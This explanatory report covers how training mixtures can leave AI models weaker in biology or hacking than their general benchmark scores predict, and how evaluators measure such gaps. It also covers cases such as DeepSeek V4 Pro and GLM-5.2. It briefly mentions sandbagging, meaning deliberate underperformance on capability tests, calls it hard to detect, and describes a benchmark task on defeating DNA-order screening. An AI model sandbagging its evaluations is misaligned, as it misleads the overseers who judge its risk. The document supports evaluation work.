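# How training choices leave AI models weaker in biology or hacking than their general scores predict

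## How a model is trained, and which skills count as hazardous

Before releasing a large AI model, many developers test it for hazard-relevant skills, which are abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Much of this testing covers practical laboratory biology and offensive security (breaking into computer systems). Sometimes a model scores near the frontier (the level of the best current models) on general benchmarks but does less well than expected in one or both of these fields, and its developer explains that it learned mainly from code and mathematics. The developer is then claiming that the model has a domain gap, a shortfall in one field compared with what its general ability predicts.

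Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) documents something close to this. Code World Model, which is built for writing and reasoning about code, has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and competes with larger models on software-engineering benchmarks. Meta found that it generally matched or scored below three other open models on hacking and biology tests. It got 78.1% on one multiple-choice set about hazardous biology, while the others got between 83.2% and 86.4%. The example is imperfect because two of the three comparison models have 120 billion and 480 billion parameters, so size might account for much of the difference, and because Meta based its verdict of little added risk on the comparison itself.

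A reviewer, meaning an outside evaluator, auditor or official who checks a developer's claims, has good reason to verify the training explanation. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that developers have an incentive to under-report biological skills or test for them half-heartedly, because doing so saves them extra safety work. They also think a low score is easier to interpret than a high one, since a model that does badly on these benchmarks probably adds little risk. A misleading low score is therefore harmful, because people will act on it.

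*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, argues that training favours skills that are easy to validate, coding above all, and that dangerous capabilities therefore emerge unevenly across fields. CSIS offers no training data to support this, and a general tendency doesn't establish what happened in any single model. But the mechanism is plausible enough that the explanation shouldn't be dismissed, and whether it applies depends on what the developer did at each stage of training.

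### From raw text to a finished model

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the recipe of one large model, Beam, from the first stage to the last.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The developer's main choice at this stage is the pretraining mixture, meaning the kinds of text the model learns from and the share and number of tokens of each. For Beam, English web pages and code each made up about 35% of the tokens, and a category labelled STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) made up another 24%. The breakdown has no separate figure for biology.

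Reflection AI collected 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, 27% of which were code. It trained Beam on the code 2.3 times on average and on non-English web pages only 0.7 times, which raised code to 35% of training. Repeating some sources so that they count for more than their natural share is called upsampling.

Filters also change the mix of training data. Reflection AI found that a standard set of quality filters for web text would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its technical web data, so it wrote separate filters for each domain. A developer who kept the standard filters could unintentionally end up with a model short of technical knowledge. Reflection AI also deliberately kept malware source code and collections of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) out of Beam's training data.

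Reflection AI chose among possible changes to the mixture using ablations, which compare training runs that differ in one ingredient. It ran them on smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters, and kept a change if it made training more efficient without hurting stability or later test scores. It measured efficiency by how little compute a model needed to learn to predict text it hadn't seen, and it validated the recipe on code and web pages, so a change that weakened the model's knowledge of virology might well go unnoticed.

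The next stage, mid-training, is a shorter run on a more specialised mixture of data. Beam's first mid-training phase used 850 billion tokens, of which 45% covered coding skills, 30% STEM and 15% general knowledge. The rest was carried over from pretraining so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned. Other models produced much of the new material by rewriting papers and textbooks as worked problems, tutorials and tasks with checkable answers. A second phase, of 100 billion tokens, trained Beam to handle very long documents. In its experiments for that phase, Reflection AI often saw scores on long documents rise while other scores fell, and it tried different weightings to find an acceptable compromise. Until post-training begins, the model is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't yet been trained to be a usable assistant.

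Post-training starts with supervised examples, which are finished responses that the model learns to imitate. Reflection AI kept this phase short and used it mostly to teach formats and to get the model to reason before answering. It relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. When a program can do the checking, as with a calculation that has one right answer or software that must pass its tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model practises in environments, which are simulated workspaces that each hold tasks and a checker. A typical environment for Beam contained a snapshot of a software project, a description of a change to make, and tests that failed before the change and passed after it.

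At this stage the developer chooses which fields the model practises in, as well as the tasks, their difficulty and their order. Reflection AI cut a pool of several million tasks down to nearly one million, and Beam made over 100 million attempts in four weeks. The tasks came from mathematics, STEM, competitive programming, software engineering, command-line use, web search, general tool use and professional knowledge work. Neither laboratory biology nor offensive security was listed as a separate category.

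The method compares several attempts at the same task, so if they all fail, the model has no better attempt to learn from. Reflection AI screened out tasks that were too hard or too easy for the model. In a field where a model starts out failing at almost everything, adding tasks may therefore achieve little until the earlier stages of training have given it some basic skill.

Training a model in one field can also improve it in fields it didn't practise, an effect called transfer. Beam practised no searching or browsing for the first 83% of its reinforcement learning, yet its score on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. These are two points in a single run, so we can't tell which part of the training caused the gain. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a model's abilities from its list of training tasks alone.

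The last training stage for Beam was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Reflection AI had trained two specialist models, one for reasoning and long tasks and one for safe behaviour, and used distillation to merge them. A developer chooses the teachers and how much weight each gets, and the merged model need not behave like either. The safety specialist's success at refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during its own reinforcement learning, and the merger then lowered it by 4.4%. Distillation also complicates explanations based on training data, because the model being trained can pick up skills that its teacher learned from different data.

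### What the hazard tests contain

The biology tests that developers most often report are sets of questions. In the Virology Capabilities Test, the model has to troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses, and many questions require tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every correct one and no others. Ten statements allow over a thousand possible selections, so guessing earns little credit. Of the 279 questions in the July 2026 version, 172 need images, so a text-only result covers only the other 107. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, on which Code World Model scored 78.1%, has simpler questions. Ho and Berg compare them to a science quiz and give more weight to the virology test.

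Other biology tests give the model tasks to do on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three. In one task the model programs a laboratory robot, and in another it designs pieces of DNA that fit together. A program checks the results of both against fixed criteria. The third task measures whether the model could defeat the safety screening of DNA orders. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that built the benchmark, says in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that the aim is to find out what models can do rather than what they know.

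Security tests cover a wider range. *PACEbench* (2025) surveys earlier tests, which range from knowledge questions through puzzles to simulated attacks with many steps. The puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small prepared system and recover a hidden string of text. The model passes only if it produces the exact string. Cybench, a public set that Meta used, has 40 of these challenges from past professional-level competitions.

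Newer tests use flaws from real software projects, which are less tidy than puzzles. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a written description of a known flaw and the program's source code, and the model must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The test includes 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole cycle of finding a flaw, proving it and repairing it.

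*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets towards controlling a program, which takes much more than crashing it. The model receives a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the fix. The paper records how far the model gets on a ladder of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. It uses 41 flaws, with V8's usual defences switched on.

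The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on whole attacks against simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines on 4 subnets. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, so it is easier to attack than a well-guarded real one.

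### Knowing, doing and being willing

A model may score low on any of these tests because it lacks the knowledge, cannot carry out a long piece of work, or refuses to help. The explanation based on training in code and mathematics covers knowledge and practice, but not refusals, which developers shape with separate safety training.

A single score makes it hard to separate knowledge of biology from coding skill. *Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces pairs of tasks that share the same scientific content, but only one task in each pair requires code. Some frontier models scored close to full marks without code and close to zero with it, and the ranking of models could flip between the two versions. There are only two such pairs, so this is early evidence, but it suggests that a model can fail a biology task for reasons that have little to do with biology. A model trained mainly on code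 would presumably have the opposite profile, so a test that mixes the two skills could overstate its ability in biology.

In security, too, when a model stalls partway through "The Last Ones", AISI can't tell from its progress alone whether the step was beyond its hacking skill or it had lost track of a long plan. Short puzzles require less planning, so comparing results on the two kinds of test helps separate these causes, but only roughly, because their technical demands also differ.

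A model can score low on a test of ability because it is unwilling to do the task, even if it is able to. The most obvious case is an open refusal. Meta also noticed what it calls "soft refusals" from gpt-oss-120b, one of its comparison models, which sometimes gave general advice on solving a capture-the-flag challenge but took none of the steps. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be even harder to spot.

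The scoring method affects how much of this a reader can see. On a set of free-response biology questions, Reflection AI counted refusals separately, and leaving them out raised Beam's accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it marked anything other than the exact right selection as wrong, so a refusal would have received the same score as a wrong answer.

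## Measuring whether a skill lags behind general ability

The measure of a domain gap is the residual, which is a model's domain score minus the score predicted from its general ability. If models with the same general ability usually solve 45% of a set of hacking challenges and the model under review solves 30%, its residual is −15 percentage points. A low score on a hazard test isn't enough to show a gap, because a weak model scores low on nearly everything.

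Meta compared Code World Model's biology result with those of three other models, not with the score its own general ability would predict, so the result isn't a residual in this sense. To get a residual, a reviewer needs a number for general ability and a way to convert it into an expected score on the hazard test. The main methods for this come from the statistics of school exams.

### Item response theory

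The share of questions a student gets right depends on the exam as well as the student. Item response theory separates the two by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, using the record of which questions each student got right. Researchers can then compare students who sat different exams, if the exams overlap enough.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used this approach to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. AI models take the place of students, and benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. CAISI chose the simplest version of the theory, in which a model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

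p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where gaining 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten and gaining 200 multiplies them by about three.

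CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to find the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the successes and failures. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Each model gets a single θ for all five, so the formula cannot represent a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking. The fitted θ for such a model falls between its mathematics and hacking abilities. The model will therefore solve more mathematics tasks and fewer hacking tasks than the formula predicts, and these differences are the residuals.

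The predicted score for a whole field is the average of p over its tasks, and this average rises more slowly with ability than p does on one task. Suppose half the tasks have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty +2. A model that improves from θ = 0 to θ = 1 goes from 50% to 61%, whereas it would go from 50% to 73% if every task had difficulty 0. The expected score therefore depends on the spread of task difficulties as well as their average.

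### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its versions for single fields

Records of individual answers are often unavailable, and the research group Epoch AI therefore works with whole benchmark scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar formula with one addition. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which reflects the spread of difficulty among its tasks. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same shortfall in ability would therefore look much bigger on ARC-AGI.

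Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a difference of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corrects for known errors in the questions. It uses each model's best score across different settings. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score, because scores outside that range are poor measures of ability.

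Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single fields. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit, then estimates a model's capability again using only its scores in one field. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well than that on other benchmarks. The difference of +5 ECI points is a residual.

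This residual is smaller than the real difference between mathematics and the other fields, because the mathematics scores also count towards the general score of 155. If the general score is a weighted average in which mathematics has weight w, the residual is (1 − w) times the real difference. For example, if w were one third, the other fields alone would give 152.5, and the real difference would be 7.5.

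A Math ECI or a software engineering ECI can be based on as few as two benchmarks. Epoch gives a 90% uncertainty interval, calculated partly by drawing random samples from a model's scores, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the index each time. With two benchmarks, half of those samples are one benchmark counted twice. An interval from so little data is hard to trust, and it can't reflect what a third benchmark might have shown.

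These indices compare a model only with other models. Epoch scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show long-term trends within a field or a weakness common to all models. If every developer neglected laboratory biology, a biology index built this way would still put the typical model at its general score.

Epoch had to treat security differently because only two of the 59 benchmarks in the general index, Cybench and ExploitBench, test hacking. To build its Cyber ECI, Epoch adds 34 security benchmarks, refits the whole set with an older version of its method, and then recalculates each model's capability from the security scores. The general ECI shown beside it comes from the published fit, so the two are calculated slightly differently. But because the general index includes almost no hacking, it is a fairly clean baseline for measuring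 a gap in hacking.

The 34 extra benchmarks in the first Cyber ECI, from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came from about fifteen sets of tests, so they aren't 34 independent measurements. For example, the index counted four difficulty levels of AISI's capture-the-flag challenges as four benchmarks, which gave those challenges more weight. The scores also came from developers, companies and public leaderboards with different rules. Some counted a single attempt at each task, while others gave the model credit if any of 8 or more attempts succeeded.

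*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several benchmarks of biology skills, from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code for laboratory machines. The index uses the same method as the ECI, and SecureBio runs its tests with identical configurations, so the index avoids the mixture of rules in the Cyber ECI. But refusals count against a model, so a newer model can score below an older one in the same family because its developer has added safeguards. In SecureBio's tests, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35–90% of some sets of biology questions.

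A lag in biology can be measured by plotting a Bio Capabilities Index against a general ECI for many models and finding how far the model under review falls below the trend line. This is safer than subtracting the ECI from the biology index, which would be a mistake unless both had the same anchors, even if refusals did not affect the scores.

### Do models really have profiles?

The evidence indicates that one underlying ability largely, but not entirely, determines current models' scores. If it determined them entirely, a model trained mostly on code would be no worse at biology than other models of the same general level, and the developer's explanation would fail. General ability would not help predict a model's score in a particular skill if skills were completely separate.

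Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 62% within a category and 46% across categories. The remaining variation is large enough for models to have substantial individual strengths and weaknesses, though some of it is noise in the tests.

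Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. The correlations also depend on which models are included, because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test. Reviewers usually care about comparing models released within a few months of each other, and the correlations among those could be much weaker. Epoch also had no separate categories for security or biology.

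*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ECI method, found that a single capability number accounted on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and for 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the differences between actual and predicted scores followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

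Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) adds to this evidence by comparing the general and field-specific indices of successive Claude models. Their software engineering scores have been above their general scores in most generations, including recent ones, and their mathematics scores have been below. So a developer's models can keep similar strengths and weaknesses across generations, as one would expect if training choices matter. However, the mathematics gap has narrowed, and it was within 1 point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A developer therefore can't explain a new model's low score by pointing to a gap in earlier models.

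Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain the most variation. One general factor explained about half of the variation. A second, much weaker factor, of borderline statistical significance, combined strength in long computer tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

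The same article distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance everywhere, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Only the contingent world leaves much room for missing training data to cause a gap. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, though according to the article both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, because they reflect what developers chose to train as well as how skills depend on each other.

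An alternative is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that require many actions), and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicts scores left out of the fit much better than using one. Hazardous-biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy fall on the same axis as FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Existing models that do well on one have therefore tended to do well on the other, and a model with excellent mathematics and poor biology knowledge would be unusual.

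Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and repeated runs produced different axes until the modellers added assumptions. One assumption was that each new release in a family tends to improve on the last. This is reasonable for forecasting, but it raises the estimate for a new model where scores are missing, which makes a domain gap harder to find.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: an apparent gap that mostly disappears

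CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, show how easily comparing scores can suggest a gap. They also cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |
| Mathematics (average of three tests) | 98% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
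| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scores within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics but 39 points behind it in hacking. A developer who looked only at these two areas might attribute the gap to training on mathematics and code.

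Mathematics is a poor guide to general ability here, because GPT-5.4 mini averages 92% on it despite being more than 500 points below GPT-5.5 overall. It is better to compare DeepSeek, whose overall score is 800, with models of similar overall ability. GPT-5.4 mini, at 749, solved 32% of the hacking challenges, and Opus 4.6, at 999, solved 46%. DeepSeek's overall score is about a fifth of the way between theirs, and a fifth of the 14-point difference in challenges solved is about 3 points. DeepSeek's predicted score on the challenges is therefore about 35%, and its residual is about −3 points.

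Other tests support this reading. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 5.2 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on the hacking challenges, 4.5 times on PortBench and 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2. The gap was only slightly larger on hacking, so most of DeepSeek's shortfall there wasn't specific to security.

There is still weak evidence of a small gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro equalled or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all seven non-security tests given to both, by up to 7 points, but only tied with it on hacking. The scores are too imprecise to support a stronger conclusion. A score of 32% on 285 challenges has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the scores used to make the prediction have errors of similar size. If these errors are independent, the 95% interval for the residual runs from about −10 to +4, and allowing for uncertainty in the overall abilities would widen it.

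Another problem with the example is that CAISI ran only a subset of the hacking challenges on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the 32% with its item response model. If that estimate relies partly on V4 Pro's results in other fields, it will be closer to what general ability predicts, and a real gap will look smaller than it is. A reviewer should ask for V4 Pro's score on the challenges it attempted.

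Hacking also makes up a fifth of the overall ability score, which shrinks the measured gap by about a fifth, for the same reason as with the Math ECI. A rough correction is to treat 32% on the challenges as equivalent to 749 points, GPT-5.4 mini's overall score. DeepSeek's ability in the other four fields would then be about 813, its predicted hacking score nearly 36%, and its residual closer to −4. The correction is tiny here because the gap is tiny, but it would matter more for a model with a severe weakness, so the baseline should leave out the domain under review.

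The choice of the remaining benchmarks can matter much more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro at about the level of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's put it near GPT-5, an older and weaker model. A reviewer who accepted DeepSeek's comparison would expect V4 Pro to match Opus 4.6's hacking score of about 46%, and would find a residual of −14. V4 Pro's actual hacking score is the same in both calculations, and almost all of the gap comes from a flattering estimate of its general ability.

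This can happen without a developer intending it. Companies naturally report the tests their models do well on, and some train with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were held out, which makes them harder to train for.

A baseline can also be lopsided when nobody has cherry-picked the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A model trained mainly in those fields will have a high general score on such a set, so its biology residual will almost certainly be negative. The residual would be real, but it would compare biology with mathematics and reasoning rather than with general ability as a whole.

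### GLM-5.2: strong mathematics, weak exploits, no clear gap

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates another Chinese open-weight model whose strong mathematics results could suggest a domain gap. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on the OTIS-AIME mathematics test and 91.4% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, compared with 97.1% and 90.9% for Anthropic's much stronger Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4%, while Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%.

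GLM-5.2 has a large deficit on ExploitBench, but it also has one on PortBench, where it scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Like DeepSeek V4 Pro, it falls behind on every test hard enough to separate it from the leaders.

For this report, CAISI also fitted a separate item response model to the security results alone, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By this measure, GLM-5.2 ranks no lower in cyber ability than it does overall, and may rank slightly higher.

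Matching models by release date is only a rough substitute for calculating a residual. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have their own strengths and weaknesses, and if Opus 4.6 were weak in security for its date, the February match would make GLM-5.2 look better than it should. The overall score also includes security again. A proper comparison would fit a general score to the other four fields, use it to predict each model's cyber ability, and measure the difference between GLM-5.2's actual and predicted results.

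The two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored within about two points of each other on all seven of the software, science and mathematics tests in CAISI's July results. On the hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, about 7 points higher than DeepSeek. That gap is a little under two standard errors, and DeepSeek's score is an estimate, so chance could explain it. If the difference is real, two models with nearly the same results elsewhere can differ moderately in security. The scores don't show whether training data, practice tasks or something else would be responsible.

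### Ceilings and intervals

Both cases depend on ceiling effects, which occur when a test is so easy for the models taking it that their scores bunch near the top. This bunching hides differences between models. On a task of difficulty 0, going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises p by 23 percentage points, but going from θ = 3 to θ = 4 raises it by only 3. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so the three-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is about one problem.

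A saturated test in the baseline makes a middling model look as able as the best ones, which raises its predicted hazard score and creates a residual gap that isn't real. A saturated hazard test can instead hide a real difference between models. For example, many of the first security tests used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, and the two models seemed about equal. Epoch AI found a clear lead for Mythos Preview once newer tests such as ExploitBench were available.

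The highest achievable score on a test can be below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch estimates that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym have descriptions too vague to work from, so it treats 95% as a perfect score. For ExploitGym, a set of 898 software flaws, it uses 65%, because the benchmark's developers think only 60–70% of the flaws allow the full attack the test requires. A model that scored 60% on ExploitGym would be close to the maximum, though someone who saw only the raw score might think it had a lot left to learn.

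Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years saturate in months. In biology, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* and found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, although a harder group still does. Results on individual tasks are therefore more useful than a single percentage to a reviewer, who can drop the tasks that every recent model solves and calculate the residual from the rest.

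When only saturated tests are available, how a model solved them may still help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had an AI judge compare pairs of correct solutions from different models, then used the comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder tasks. These predictions had about a fifth of the error of predictions based on the saturated scores alone. The method covered security, science, mathematics and coding. It underestimated the first reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It may therefore be least reliable when a developer has substantially changed how it trains its models, which is often when people ask about a domain gap.

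A residual should also be reported with an interval, and the usual intervals are too narrow because they cover only chance variation within one set-up. CAISI gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score of 21.4% a standard error of 0.9. In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the same model at 24% on the same benchmark, a difference of more than two standard errors. Small changes in set-up can cause a difference this large. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer recommends. A reviewer should therefore also ask how much the score changes with a different prompt, tools or computing budget.

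Estimates are also less certain when they use fewer tests. The joint assessment gives a wider interval for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability than for other models' because the estimate uses only ExploitBench. Even with about fifteen sets of tests, Epoch's estimate that Mythos Preview was probably 7 months ahead of the trend in security had a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on a scale such as the ECI come from modelling assumptions, just as 15 IQ points need not be the same amount of intelligence at every level. If so, a residual of −5 may mean something different for a weak model and a strong one. Residuals are still useful, but this is a reason to judge them against other residuals. For example, a residual of −10 on a hazard test needs explaining if models of similar ability usually land within 4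 points of their predicted scores, but not if they often miss by 10.

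## How the pretraining mixture shapes what a model knows

A negative residual in biology doesn't show what caused it. A developer who blames the pretraining mixture is saying that the model trained on so much code that it learned little biology. Experiments support part of this explanation by showing that a model can fail to learn facts that are too rare in its training text, and that extra code can reduce factual knowledge. But a larger share of code doesn't necessarily mean less biology, and the clearest evidence comes from deliberately removing a subject from the training data, which is a much more drastic change than including too little of it.

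### How a developer sets the mixture

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, releases its training data along with its models, so outsiders can examine its mixtures in detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the mixture used to train two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It filtered out spam, adult sites, very short pages and text in languages other than English, which left about 39 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Ai2 then added academic papers, code and a few smaller sources. The last column of the table shows the tokens Ai2 used divided by the tokens it had available, so a figure above 1 means upsampling.

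| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Share of the mixture | Used ÷ available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with mathematical typesetting | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
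| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Code made up only 7% of Ai2's mixture for Olmo 3, even though Ai2 used its code three times, compared with 35% for Reflection AI's Beam. The table has no row for biology. Ai2 sorted its web pages and PDFs into 24 topics and weighted each separately, but the topics are as broad as "Science, Math, and Technology", and practical virology would be a tiny part of one or two of them. To find out how much virology Olmo 3 trained on, someone would have to search the released data.

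*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) explains how Ai2 chose each source's share of the pretraining mixture. The developer trains a few dozen or a few hundred very small models, each on a different mixture, and tests them. For Olmo 3, these models had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each. The developer then fits a formula for each test that predicts the score from the shares, and looks for the mixture with the best predicted average. Ai2 also capped repetition at about four to seven passes through any source, because training on the same text repeatedly brings diminishing returns.

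For web text, this method sharply increased the share of science and software in the mixture. In models with a billion parameters, it improved most of the 54 test results, but 13 got slightly worse.

The resulting mixture depends heavily on which tests go into the average. When Ai2 switched to tests that emphasised mathematics, coding or question answering, the method produced mixtures that favoured that skill. Chen and colleagues' own experiments used 52 tests of mathematics, code and common-sense questions. With a set like that, the method favours text about laboratory work only if it improves scores on those subjects, so a developer can neglect a field unintentionally.

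The same can happen within a topic. Ai2 ranked web pages by quality, repeated the best ones up to seven times, and dropped pages near the bottom. The examples of good text it used to train its quality classifier came mostly from chatbot conversations and a collection of simple explanations. The classifier could therefore give a low rank to useful but terse notes between laboratory workers.

After pretraining, Ai2 ran a mid-training phase on 100 billion tokens of selected data. Code and mathematics made up about 39% of those tokens, compared with about 10% in pretraining. Roughly a third came from the best web pages and PDFs, and the rest was practice questions, instructions and worked reasoning. A reviewer who looked only at the pretraining table would miss the larger share of code and mathematics.

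Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University give a much vaguer account of their open-weight model GLM-5. According to *GLM-5* (2026), pretraining used 27 trillion tokens, "prioritizing code and reasoning early on", and mid-training brought the total to 28.5 trillion. The developers gathered 28% more distinct code than for the previous model, GLM-4.5. In mid-training they added about 160 billion distinct tokens of software problems and proposed fixes.

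GLM-5 is probably a code-heavy model, but its developers also trained a classifier to recover pages with uncommon factual knowledge from medium-quality web text, and they collected more science from books and papers. The data sections give no shares or token counts by field, so GLM-5 could have trained on less biology than GLM-4.5 or on considerably more.

### Share and count

A simple calculation shows why the label "code-heavy" proves little. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 15% are code and 5 billion are practical virology. For the next model, the developer raises code to 40% and shrinks everything else in proportion. The number of virology tokens then depends on the size of the new run:

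virology tokens after = virology tokens before × T′(1 − c′) / T(1 − c),

where T is the total number of tokens and c is the share of code, and the marks ′ indicate the new run.

| Run | Total | Code | Everything else | Practical virology | Virology's share |
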